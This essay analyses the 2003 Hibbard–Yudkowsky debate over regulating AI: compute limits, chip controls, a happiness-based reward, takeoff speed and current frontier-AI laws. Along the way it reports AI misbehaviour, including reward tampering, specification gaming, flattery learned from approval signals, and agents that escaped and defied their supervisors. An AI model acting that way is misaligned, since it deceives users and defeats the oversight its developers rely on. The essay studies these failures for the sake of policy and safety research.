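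Hibbard proposed a strong public movement to push the government into regulating AI, with an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. He compared these rules to those for cars, household chemicals and pollution. He thought people would not agree to ban machines that promised wealth without work, but would welcome rules that made the machines serve them better. In his chapter *Public Education and Control* (Hibbard, 2002), he argued that this depended on a public that "understands the issues and asserts control" over the machines' design.

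Hibbard also complained that SIAI's guidelines used words such as "valid" and "good" without defining them. In a message of 16 May, he argued that SIAI was so afraid of choosing the wrong values for an AI that it had left them ambiguous, and that powerful institutions would exploit the ambiguity.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard had misidentified the danger. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world: "The problem is people doing it by accident." He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but for the reason he had given in 2001, which was that they might let people "brute-force" an AI they did not understand, and nobody could brute-force Friendliness. He thought anyone fighting over the AI's values was "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because a company that tried to build a machine devoted to its profits would get one that did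 something nobody had intended, and the owners would die with everyone else.

He then considered people who did know how to give an AI whatever values they chose. They would also know how to make it represent humanity fairly, and he found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered such a difficult skill would use it for something "so small and mean". He thought they would understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They would therefore find a way to cooperate.

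This second part is much weaker than the first. John von Neumann helped found game theory, the field the puzzle belongs to, and he reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The person who understands a machine also doesn't always decide what it is for, which was Hibbard's point about employers. Yudkowsky answered that SIAI was a nonprofit and that he was not for sale at any price, but added that he controlled only his own choices.

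The two dangers also overlap. Hibbard wrote later in the month that even well-meaning institutions might "fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish motives". A company that skips a test to launch before a rival, for example, does not mean to hurt anyone. Most safety law, including aircraft inspection, exists for this kind of case, so Yudkowsky's correction only slightly weakens the argument for regulation.

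### The six assumptions

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's politics were based on a different view of AI, and he listed six assumptions behind that view. Hibbard replied to each on 11 May.

| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's reply |
|---|---|
| 1. AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term"; intelligence means understanding long-term effects. |
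| 2. An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power also depends on algorithms, but powerful organisations will obtain the essential ones. |
| 3. There is no seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI. | He asked where this came from, and pointed to his book's discussion of how AIs would learn and evolve. |
| 4. Machine morality is easy, and anyone can make an AI that does anything. | He never said that building safe AI was easy. |
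| 5. Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | Officials already regulate nuclear plants, though regulating AI will not be simple. |
| 6. Officials can understand some variable over which society and developers are in conflict, and which matters more than the developers' greater competence. | AIs built for profit or victory could enrich their owners at everyone else's expense, or kill many people. |

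Yudkowsky rejected all six, but the case for regulation depends on only parts of them. It does not depend on the first, because a machine with its own aims is at least as good a reason for rules as an obedient tool. It does not depend on the fourth either, because if machine morality is hard, a state has more reason to stop careless projects. Hibbard's own remedy is more demanding than simply refusing permission, since a regulator can require an AI to serve everyone only if somebody knows how to build one.

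Regulators need only one claim from the second assumption, that dangerous AI takes a great deal of computing, so that they can find it. Yudkowsky's own letter partly supports this claim. If people who don't understand AI can build it only with "truly insane amounts of computing power", a limit on computing would stop exactly those people. Hibbard proposed such a limit later that month. But the amount needed may fall as methods improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who attributes much of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of computing.

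Hibbard's nuclear comparison is a poor defence of the fifth assumption. Engineers know how reactors fail and can calculate how close one is to failing. Developers have no equivalent knowledge of today's AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explained in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from a "less interpretable process", training a program to predict a very large body of data. That is close to what Yudkowsky meant by brute force. An official could still check other things that affect safety, such as the computer's size, test results and the building's security.

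Yudkowsky went further and said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to have written the same guidelines themselves. If he was right, hardly anyone was fit to build a powerful AI, which seems a better argument for restricting development than for leaving it open to everyone.

Regulation does need some version of the sixth assumption. Yudkowsky wrote that without it "there's nothing worth voting on", meaning that if a good AI benefits everyone and a bad one kills everyone, nobody's interests conflict. But people who want the same outcome can disagree about how much risk to take and how long to wait. A founder who expects fame and a fortune from being first might accept a 5 per cent chance of disaster that most bystanders would refuse. Voters don't need a theory of Friendliness to have a view on that.

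### Goertzel's diagnosis

The third assumption, about takeoff, divided the list most clearly. Durant Schoon, who defended SIAI, wanted an AI that could guide itself through a rapid takeoff, because by then humans would no longer control the situation. He wrote on 14 May, "No regulatory guidelines will be able to help us."

On 23 May Ben Goertzel called the question of a soft or hard takeoff the key point of the dispute. He thought people who expected a soft takeoff could reasonably discuss regulation and peer review, as Hibbard was doing, while much of what SIAI said was more relevant to a hard one. Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring. He was still arguing with the institute about this in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (Goertzel, 2010), where he accepted that its conclusion followed from its premises but rejected the premises.

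Yudkowsky's first letter supports Goertzel's point. Yudkowsky was concerned with AIs that "go FOOM", his term for a hard takeoff. If powerful organisations owned programs that had large social effects but could not improve themselves rapidly, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". He came close to conceding that Hibbard's regulator would make sense in a soft takeoff.

Hibbard took up Goertzel's question on 26 May. He forecast that the first intelligent machines could be decades away and that the Singularity would come years or decades after them. His main reason was the "grounding problem". He thought a machine could not reason intelligently about horses unless it connected the word to the sight, sound, smell and touch of a horse. His forecast has held up better than this reason, since language models have learned to reason about horses mostly from text.

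For regulation, the speed of a takeoff matters less than the amount of warning before it. If the public has ten years' notice, a state can license and inspect laboratories long before any machine starts to improve itself, even if the takeoff then lasts only an afternoon. Hibbard came close to this point when he asked how long people would have after they realised that machines were becoming intelligent. A hard takeoff defeats regulation if it comes without warning, or if legislators wait for it to begin before they act.

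Speed does not settle the dispute about motives either. On another mailing list that August, Sandberg pointed out that if AIs can improve themselves strongly, development becomes a "first come, first win" contest that encourages arms races. A selfish company or government would then have the most to gain in the same case where Yudkowsky saw nothing to fight over. Yudkowsky argued that the winner would not control the machine, but that would discourage a race only if the contestants believed it.

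### Prohibit, leave alone or regulate

In the same message, Hibbard set out three policies for AI: prohibit it, as Joy wanted; allow it without regulation, as SIAI and most of SL4 preferred; or allow it and regulate it. He considered a ban politically unlikely, and impossible to enforce without halting technology everywhere. He thought unregulated AI was politically impossible and almost certain to be unsafe. He called regulation "the best choice among a set of bad alternatives".

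Hibbard put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0". He gave no calculation, though the case for regulation depends heavily on this number. In a 2001 example, Yudkowsky had assumed a 20 per cent risk if nobody intervened. A clumsy law can easily increase a 20 per cent risk but can hardly increase one near 100 per cent. By the same reasoning, even a ban with a small chance of success would have been worth trying, but Hibbard gave up on bans rather quickly.

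Hibbard thought regulation would be counter-productive while no project was anywhere near real intelligence. So in practice neither he nor Yudkowsky wanted an AI law in 2003, and they were arguing about what should follow a breakthrough. Hibbard expected frightened voters to settle that, and thought politicians would be no more likely to allow unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. ChatGPT surprised the public in late 2022, and some governments have acted, but four years later the United States still does not require a licence to build the most capable models.

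Hibbard spent much of the message answering objections. One was that officials are too stupid to understand AI designs. He replied that the government had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to prove their designs safe. Requiring this is a good idea if somebody knows what would count as proof. Otherwise, an honest regulator would have to refuse every application, which would amount to the ban Hibbard thought impossible.

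A recent inspection suggests that even experts can struggle to understand what they inspect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), written by specialists with unusually good access to the company, found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of what the specialists had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, so Hibbard's informed public could not see it.

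Hibbard rejected the objection that rules would handicap honest projects and let outlaws win. He argued that outlaws would be handicapped too, because they would have to hide large computers, skilled designers and network traffic, while honest projects could have government money. He listed a federal budget of 2.3 trillion dollars and world spending on information technology of 3 trillion, and imagined a safe AI project on that scale. His answer is strong as long as AI needs large machines, but it fits badly with his own warning that governments would build AIs to value military power. He relied on democratic control to prevent that, but a movement of American voters might prefer an AI that favours Americans.

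Hibbard called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem". He hoped that non-democracies were gradually disappearing and that democracies would develop the technology first because they were richer. The first hope now looks wrong. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that classifies governments, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in its 2025 report. The second looks better, since American companies have led in AI so far, but Chinese companies are close enough to make a rule that binds only democracies uncomfortable.

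Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, and he later grew warier of what lawyers would do to regulation. He told Muehlhauser in 2015 that the American banking law of 1933 had 37 pages and its 2010 successor had 848, because the regulated businesses had paid lawyers to complicate it. He expected AI companies to do the same with help from their own AIs. He still thought it absurd to require a licence for explosives but not for superhuman AI.

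### The quarrel over democracy

By late May the argument had turned to whether ordinary people should have a say at all. Samantha Atkins, an SL4 member, wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. She thought Hibbard's faith in them was touching but undeserved. On 29 May Yudkowsky wrote that "There is no divine right of democracy". He argued that elections can make a legislature feel infallible when it is not, and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He said democracy had "known bugs" that would kill people in the case of the Singularity.

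Hibbard posted both passages on his website as short extracts from longer messages, so they show his opponents at their bluntest. He accused SIAI of contempt for the democratic process and said it reminded him of debating Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that movements that claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary people always bring misery when they get power. Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and said everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or SIAI.

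Yudkowsky and Hibbard were partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky was right that a vote cannot make an unsafe design safe, and that a confident legislature can do harm. Hibbard, much like Winner at the hearing, was asking who may take a risk on behalf of everyone else, which is not a question of expertise. He argued that anyone who wants a safe Singularity for people out of respect for them should also consult them.

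Atkins's complaint weakens Hibbard's case more than Hibbard admitted. Hibbard wanted a mass movement that understood the issues, and none existed in 2003. If he had wanted only the public's consent, he could have replied that experts would do the inspecting, so it hardly mattered whether voters knew algebra.

Yudkowsky did not apply his demand for humility to his own side. In his letter of 10 May, he admitted it was "alarming" that he did not have the full specification for a Friendly AI, and voters cannot remove a private institute when it is wrong. In May 2006 Hibbard sent him a question for the Singularity Summit, a public conference. He asked whether SIAI intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone would enforce its design without a government. In a separate message, *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006),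 he complained that the summit had no speaker in favour of regulating intelligent machines.

### Who owns frontier AI

Hibbard's prediction about ownership has come true, and the dollar amount was close. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, contained about 7 billion dollars' worth of hardware, or roughly 4 billion in 2003 dollars. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing power in the team's dataset, up from 40 per cent in 2019. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend 500 billion dollars on data centres over four years.

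In 2005 Hibbard named Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government as more likely to build AI than the Singularity Institute. He was right about Google, and about Microsoft if its investment in OpenAI counts. He overestimated governments, which have mostly bought AI rather than built it.

Ideas also spread as Hibbard expected. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its models on it. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit in 2015 with aims Hibbard would have liked, but it needed more money than donors would give. After a reorganisation in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent, although the foundation kept the power to appoint the board. That month OpenAI said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, the kind of mass personal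 contact Hibbard thought most dangerous.

The evidence on whose values the machines carry is more mixed. In July 2025 users noticed that xAI's chatbot, Grok, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions about politics. It had inferred who owned it and tried to match his views. That seems to be what Hibbard feared, but xAI described it as a fault and changed the instructions. OpenAI's escaped agents and its cancelled Astra model were also failures that the company did not want. So far, Hibbard has been right that wealthy organisations would own the machines, but the worst known incidents have been accidents, as Yudkowsky said.

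### The evidence on takeoff speed

A hard takeoff would require AI to take over AI research, and companies have begun to publish figures on how much of that research AI does. Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In February the share had been under 1 per cent, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading a task meant doing most of it from a general instruction under human supervision. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work and did none of it without people.

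Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for this estimate. Claude studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude graded how automated it was. Hibbard had expected safe AIs to check one another's designs, but graders built from the same model may share its mistakes. Publishing the numbers was still useful. Hibbard had trusted whistle-blowers in an open society to reveal such information, but Anthropic introduced *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* by saying that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

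The share of research work that Claude does is different from how much it speeds research up. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If it did 90 per cent of the work ten times faster, research would go 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3, times as fast. However fast Claude became at that 90 per cent, the overall speedup would stay below ten times, because people would still do the remaining tenth at their old speed. The Decoder reported that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The limit disappears only if AI takes over nearly everything, including the choice of what to try next. On difficult choices of that kind, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's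 *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Direct estimates of the speed-up are rough. In July, METR (2026) cited two sets of self-reported productivity gains, one about fourfold and the other about twofold, and noted that both reports included strong cautions.

Another measure is pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

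This looks like the start of a takeoff, but it could also have a more ordinary cause. LessWrong user gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once. If so, the steep stretch should be temporary. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported that two broader indexes of what models can do show no such break. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April. So progress has probably sped up, but by less than seven times.

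Goertzel's "semi-hard takeoff" describes the approach better than either extreme, because legislators have had years of warning rather than days or hours. A sudden last stage is still possible, since progress could speed up sharply once people no longer do the final tenth of the work. A regulator would have to be in place before then.

Developers have started to discuss limits of their own. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each company cross a limit only when it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agreed that developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but pointed out that loss does not reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific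 problems. Limits like Pachocki's would give officials the kind of variable Yudkowsky doubted they could understand. But the companies would enforce these limits themselves, and Hibbard wanted an agency because he did not trust companies to do that.

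## Hibbard's draft rule: a computing limit, chip controls and inspectors

On 26 May 2003, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would make a safe Singularity more likely if the government tried to enforce it. He said no supporter of AI regulation had yet managed to do so. Hibbard posted an answer on 29 May and called it his "initial crack at it". His answer comes closer than any other proposal of the period to a law that a legislature could have debated.

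### The rule and its terms

Hibbard's rule covers any machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations a second. Such a machine must have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Based on various experts' opinions, he guessed that N should be about 10^15, or a million billion. He wanted a limit high enough to leave ordinary computing alone but low enough that machines below it could not be much more intelligent than humans.

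In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a score for the results and learns to favour the actions that score well. The reinforcement value is whatever the score measures, such as winning for a chess program. Under Hibbard's rule, a second program, trained on examples by experts in human behaviour, would produce the score by recognising happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. The word "initial" lets the machine develop further values from the first one, much as a baby that starts out liking warmth, milk and smiles comes to love its mother.

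Hibbard preferred a reinforcement value to written commands such as Asimov's laws, which he thought nobody could make unambiguous. In a message of 26 May, he applied the grounding problem to goals, arguing that a machine needs some value to drive its learning before it can understand a goal stated in words. He accepted that nobody could trace an AI's detailed thoughts, but he believed people could predict that it would try to satisfy its values.

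Most weather models do not learn, so the rule would not apply to them, however fast they ran. The owner of a "mundane" learning program, one in no danger of becoming intelligent, could apply for an exemption, and inspectors would check how the owner used the program. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

Hibbard's draft defines learning too loosely, as any change over time in a machine's responses to inputs. A bank's database gives a different answer after every deposit, so a large enough one would need an exemption. A dangerous model might escape the rule if its makers trained it elsewhere and then froze it.

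The word "only" causes more trouble. Today's language models first learn to predict text, and nobody scores that stage by human happiness, so the rule would outlaw all of them above the limit. Hibbard soon allowed machines to learn prediction for its own sake, provided that happiness alone shaped how they behaved towards the world. He expected professionals to write a real regulation much longer than his, and they would have had to fill gaps like these.

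### Who could build such machines

Hibbard offered a strict and a looser way to enforce the rule. Under the strict version, only a government project could develop learning machines above N, except mundane ones. He modelled it on the Manhattan Project. Companies could take part, and the project could pursue competing designs, as the original had with its two bombs. He hoped its huge budget would draw talented designers away from outlaw projects. Under the looser version, the state would also license private projects and place inspectors inside their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were following the rule. In both versions, the national academies of science and engineering would oversee a review of every design.

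Enforcement would have to last only until the Singularity, after which Hibbard expected safe AIs to take over the job. This would make enforcement cheaper, but no regulator could then correct the goal if Hibbard had chosen it badly. Inspectors would also make every team adopt that goal, so competing designs would offer little protection if it were flawed.

Hibbard proposed to find illegal projects by watching both computers and people. He wanted chips controlled at the factory, because few people could build a chip factory while anyone could buy chips. Every chip faster than N/M, with M equal to 1,000 or 10,000, would contain a mechanism to detect when it was working in a large cluster on a tightly coupled problem, one whose parts must constantly exchange results. The chip would then stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. The government could also ban open sales of these chips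 and reserve them for inspected computer centres.

He borrowed the mechanism from TCPA, an industry scheme for building copyright protection into chips, which he opposed. In his column *Should Standard Oil Own the Roads?*, Hibbard (2003) had compared TCPA to the chip that fascist governments in science fiction implant in everyone's head. His two positions are compatible, because he objected in the column to limiting freedom when only property was at stake, and he thought AI put lives at stake. But the mechanism could switch off more than unlicensed AI clusters, and he did not say how he would stop a government from abusing it. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, raised a similar objection in August 2025, when it argued publicly against building kill switches into its products because hackers could exploit them.

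Hibbard expected the police to find offenders through informers. He thought a project as ambitious as AI would need many participants, some of whom would take bribes or fall out and report one another. This is plausible for a criminal gang but less so for a state laboratory, whose staff may think they are serving their country. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, ran for about fifteen years before a senior scientist defected.

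For other countries, he proposed treaties that would prohibit the military use of learning machines above N, with international bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to coordinate inspections. The IAEA was a mixed precedent, since North Korea had expelled its inspectors five months earlier. IAEA inspectors also have an easier job, because they can measure uranium. The same computer can plan a vaccination campaign or a bombing campaign, so inspectors enforcing a ban on military use would need to know what it was running.

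### What the numbers mean

The table compares N with machines of Hibbard's time and with a current AI chip.

| Machine or limit | Operations per second | Compared with N |
|---|---|---|
| One PlayStation 2 games console | about 6 × 10^9 | about 160,000 times below |
| Chip limit with M = 10,000 | 10^11 | 10,000 times below |
| Chip limit with M = 1,000 | 10^12 | 1,000 times below |
| Earth Simulator, Japan | 4 × 10^13 | 25 times below |
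| One Nvidia B200 chip, 16-bit arithmetic | about 2.25 × 10^15 | more than twice as fast |
| A million PlayStation 2s | about 6 × 10^15 | about 6 times as fast |

Hibbard's limit would have allowed the Earth Simulator, the fastest computer in the world in 2003. He linked to a photograph of it to show what the first intelligent machine would probably look like. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner exceeded the limit when it passed 10^15 operations a second, but it was nowhere near intelligent.

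Whether a single AI chip now exceeds N depends on how precise an operation has to be, which Hibbard's draft did not specify. AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and a B200 chip performs more than 2 × 10^15 operations a second on those, over twice N. Scientific programs often use 64-bit numbers, on which the same chip performs only about 4 × 10^13 operations a second, roughly the speed of the whole Earth Simulator and 25 times below N. American export controls solved the precision problem in 2022 by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number.

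Hibbard's chip limits became outdated even sooner. He thought 10^12 operations a second would be enough for pictures and sound, and that chip technology would reach its limit at about that speed anyway. A good phone now exceeds it, so a ban on open sales at that level would cover ordinary phones.

The last row of the table is one of Hibbard's own "wild cards". He imagined Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2s and hiring gifted designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan. The consoles would have cost about 200 dollars each, or 200 million dollars in total. Dividing N by M ensures that fewer than M chips at the per-chip limit cannot add up to N, but a buyer can always get more chips that are slower. Each console would be too weak for the rule to require a detector, yet together they would be six times over the total limit, N. Ordinary network connections would have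 made them very inefficient on a tightly coupled problem, so the scheme would still have forced an evader to waste a lot of money.

Current laws mostly set their limits by the total number of operations used to train a model instead. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, which a machine running at exactly N would take about 3,200 years to perform. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need a machine running at about 13,000 times N, so Hibbard's limit was far stricter than California's.

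A speed limit applies to a computer before anyone has used it, and an inspector can roughly check compliance by counting chips. But the limit also covers many machines that nobody will ever use for AI. A limit on total training computation excludes those machines and covers a slow computer that runs for long enough. But to apply it, the inspector has to know what the computer did for months, which usually means trusting the developer's records.

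Neither measure deals well with a copied model. By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs two operations per active parameter for each word fragment it produces. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs 2 × 10^11 operations per fragment, and a machine just below N could in principle produce about 5,000 fragments a second, far more than any person can write. Someone who stole such a model could run it within Hibbard's limit without having to train it.

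### The dispute over happiness

In his reply of 29 May, Yudkowsky did not address the computing limit, at least in the passages that Hibbard preserved, but criticized the goal. He wrote that a machine could satisfy Hibbard's definition of happiness by giving everyone "euphoride", a pleasure drug, or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. The machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people and expected to win a fight with them. If so, inspectors would find nothing wrong until it was too late to stop the machine.

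Hibbard answered that only an unintelligent machine would behave like this. An intelligent one would build a model of the world to predict long-term effects. It would learn that happiness goes with a loving family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and that drug addiction goes with misery. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

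The example supports Hibbard less than he thought. He wanted his wife to be happy, and he could tell from her voice that she was. His rule would reward a machine for making people sound happy. More intelligence would help the machine predict which actions produce that sound, but would give it no reason to care whether the people were happy.

Yudkowsky added that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design, which he called "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence. Yudkowsky had nearly met his own challenge, since a ban on one training method is at least specific. He also said the draft demonstrated how democracy's faults would get people killed, which was unfair because no voter or legislator had seen it.

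Hibbard revised the design in a 2004 paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, which proposed two sets of learning processes. The first would keep relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the people it currently recognised agreed with it. The second would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for happiness as judged by the first. The machine would weight long-term happiness heavily, to discourage it from offering quick pleasures that end badly. It would also give more weight to relieving misery than to making happy people happier, like a mother who attends most to the child who needs her most.

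To stop the machine from killing unhappy people, Hibbard suggested that it keep counting them after death at the maximum level of unhappiness. But this would give the machine a reason to keep a dying person alive in agony against their will. Errors in recognizing people could also reinforce themselves, because if the machine wrongly counted something as a person, that thing's agreement would help decide who counted next.

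The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book that Bostrom was editing. He quoted a 2001 article in which Hibbard proposed giving machines "unconditional love for all humans" by hard-wiring the ability to recognise happiness, and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. He also retold a story about a US Army neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The pictures with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise cloudy weather instead. The story may be a legend, but in 2018 John Zech and colleagues found a similar fault in a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, which had partly learned to recognise which hospital each image came from.

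Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with the army's primitive network, and that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than any person. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario a contradiction, because it required a machine that was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but could not tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered that more computing power would not help, because even a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake if trained on the same photographs. He argued that people call the mistake stupid only because they know what the programmers wanted. In the last round, he distinguished telling two things apart from putting them in the right class. Suppose a machine learns from three pictures of human smiles, labelled as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled as bad.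 Later it is shown two more human smiles and three molecular smiley faces. It can easily tell the smileys from the smiles, but nothing in its training settles whether "good" meant happy people or curved mouths, because both rules fit all fifteen examples.

Hibbard replied that almost everyone agrees a smiley face is not a human being, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with agreement, since the machine could build tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" and count them as agreement. He later used the dispute in *Magical Categories* as an example of how people mistake their own categories for features of the world.

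Another SL4 member, Robin Lee Powell, made a simpler version of Yudkowsky's drug objection, writing that a machine that knew where the brain's pleasure centres were would leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that most people would not recognise the result as lasting satisfaction with life, so the machine would not either. Powell said the difference was that he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's AI cared only about what makes them happy.

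On 7 June 2006 Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he repudiated hard-wired recognition, and a week later he wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 article. In September 2012, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) accepted that an AI built on his idea would get more reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, two other AI theorists, with describing the general problem, and called the smiley-face argument "moot".

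Hibbard had therefore conceded something close to the drug objection but nothing about the smileys, and he was roughly right on both. Today's language models can tell a smiley from a person and explain why the difference matters, so he was right that capable machines would learn human categories. But a machine can correctly interpret what people mean and still do something else. OpenAI's escaped agents, for example, acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' wishes but continued anyway.

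Everitt and Hutter (2016) described another failure that neither man had stressed. An agent trained by reward has an incentive to tamper with the sensor that measures the reward, and it can then ignore both people and mannequins. Everitt and Hutter proposed that the agent treat its reward as evidence about what it should value, rather than as the thing it values.

Developers have since tried a mild version of Hibbard's plan. Many train one program to predict which answers people will prefer and then use its scores to train a language model, much as Hibbard wanted a program trained to recognize happiness to supply the reward. The method made chatbots far more useful but also taught them to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model agreed with users too readily. The company explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term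 feedback. Hibbard had partly anticipated this problem in 2004, when he warned against rewarding immediate pleasure. But the case supports Yudkowsky's main point, that a machine trained on signs of approval will learn to produce those signs.

It does not show that such training is "invariably fatal". Users noticed the flattery within days, and the model could not resist correction. A commenter on *the era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment* pointed out that reward might teach a machine habits and aversions instead of a single-minded desire for reward. Many human values seem to have formed this way, which was Hibbard's point about babies. Another view in the same discussion was that developers will patch each failure they find, and the patches will hold in every case they test until one eventually fails.

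The dates matter more for regulation than the verdict. If Congress had enacted the draft in 2003, every powerful learning machine would have needed a judge of happiness that experts had trained in advance. Within three years, Hibbard rejected that method if it meant fixing the judgement permanently, and within ten he gave up the whole idea. Yudkowsky's theory would have been no better as a statute, since by June 2006 he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct.

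### What current laws require

Legislators have since avoided the part of the draft that failed. The EU and three American states now have laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models. *New York RAISE Act* (the news site The Paypers, November 2026) summarises the state laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois audits.

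| Law | Duties begin | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, secure it, report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
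| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year |

None of these laws prescribes what an AI should value or requires a licence to build one. The Sanders–Casar bill would require a charter, which puts it closer to Hibbard's looser version than any law now in force. The EU also bans some uses of AI outright. Since February 2025, employers and schools there may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. That ban would have been a problem for Hibbard's proposal, because his machine would have had to infer everyone's emotions this way all the time.

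A duty to disclose stays useful for longer than a required goal, because it remains meaningful when the technology changes. But it constrains companies less, since a company can publish a weak safety framework, follow it faithfully and comply with the law. The fines are also small relative to the companies' revenue. New York's law applies to developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is 1 million dollars, less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

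Illinois's audits are the nearest equivalent of Hibbard's inspectors, though the auditors visit once a year and the inspectors would have had a permanent place in the design team. By 2020 Hibbard no longer trusted such arrangements. He argued in *Preserving Human Freedom in the Information Age* (2020) that hidden information about AI would become so valuable that any third-party auditor would face an unacceptable conflict of interest. He wanted everyone to have access to the source code and design documents of every system that affected them. His new proposals included no computing limit or compulsory goal.

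That would expose dishonest designs, but it would also give dangerous ones to anyone with enough computers to use them, which the 2003 draft had tried to prevent. Hibbard had once wanted treaties against military use of powerful learning machines, but he now accepted that secrecy might be allowed for military equipment that exchanged information only with uniformed personnel.

### How thresholds age

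Hibbard saw that his limit, N, might become too high. In another of his wild cards, Goertzel's Novamente project reaches human-level intelligence with just 10^11 operations a second. That is one ten-thousandth of N, so a single machine just within the limit could run almost 10,000 such minds. Novamente never came close to human-level intelligence, but any limit on computing would stop restraining intelligence once intelligence needed less computing than the limit allowed.

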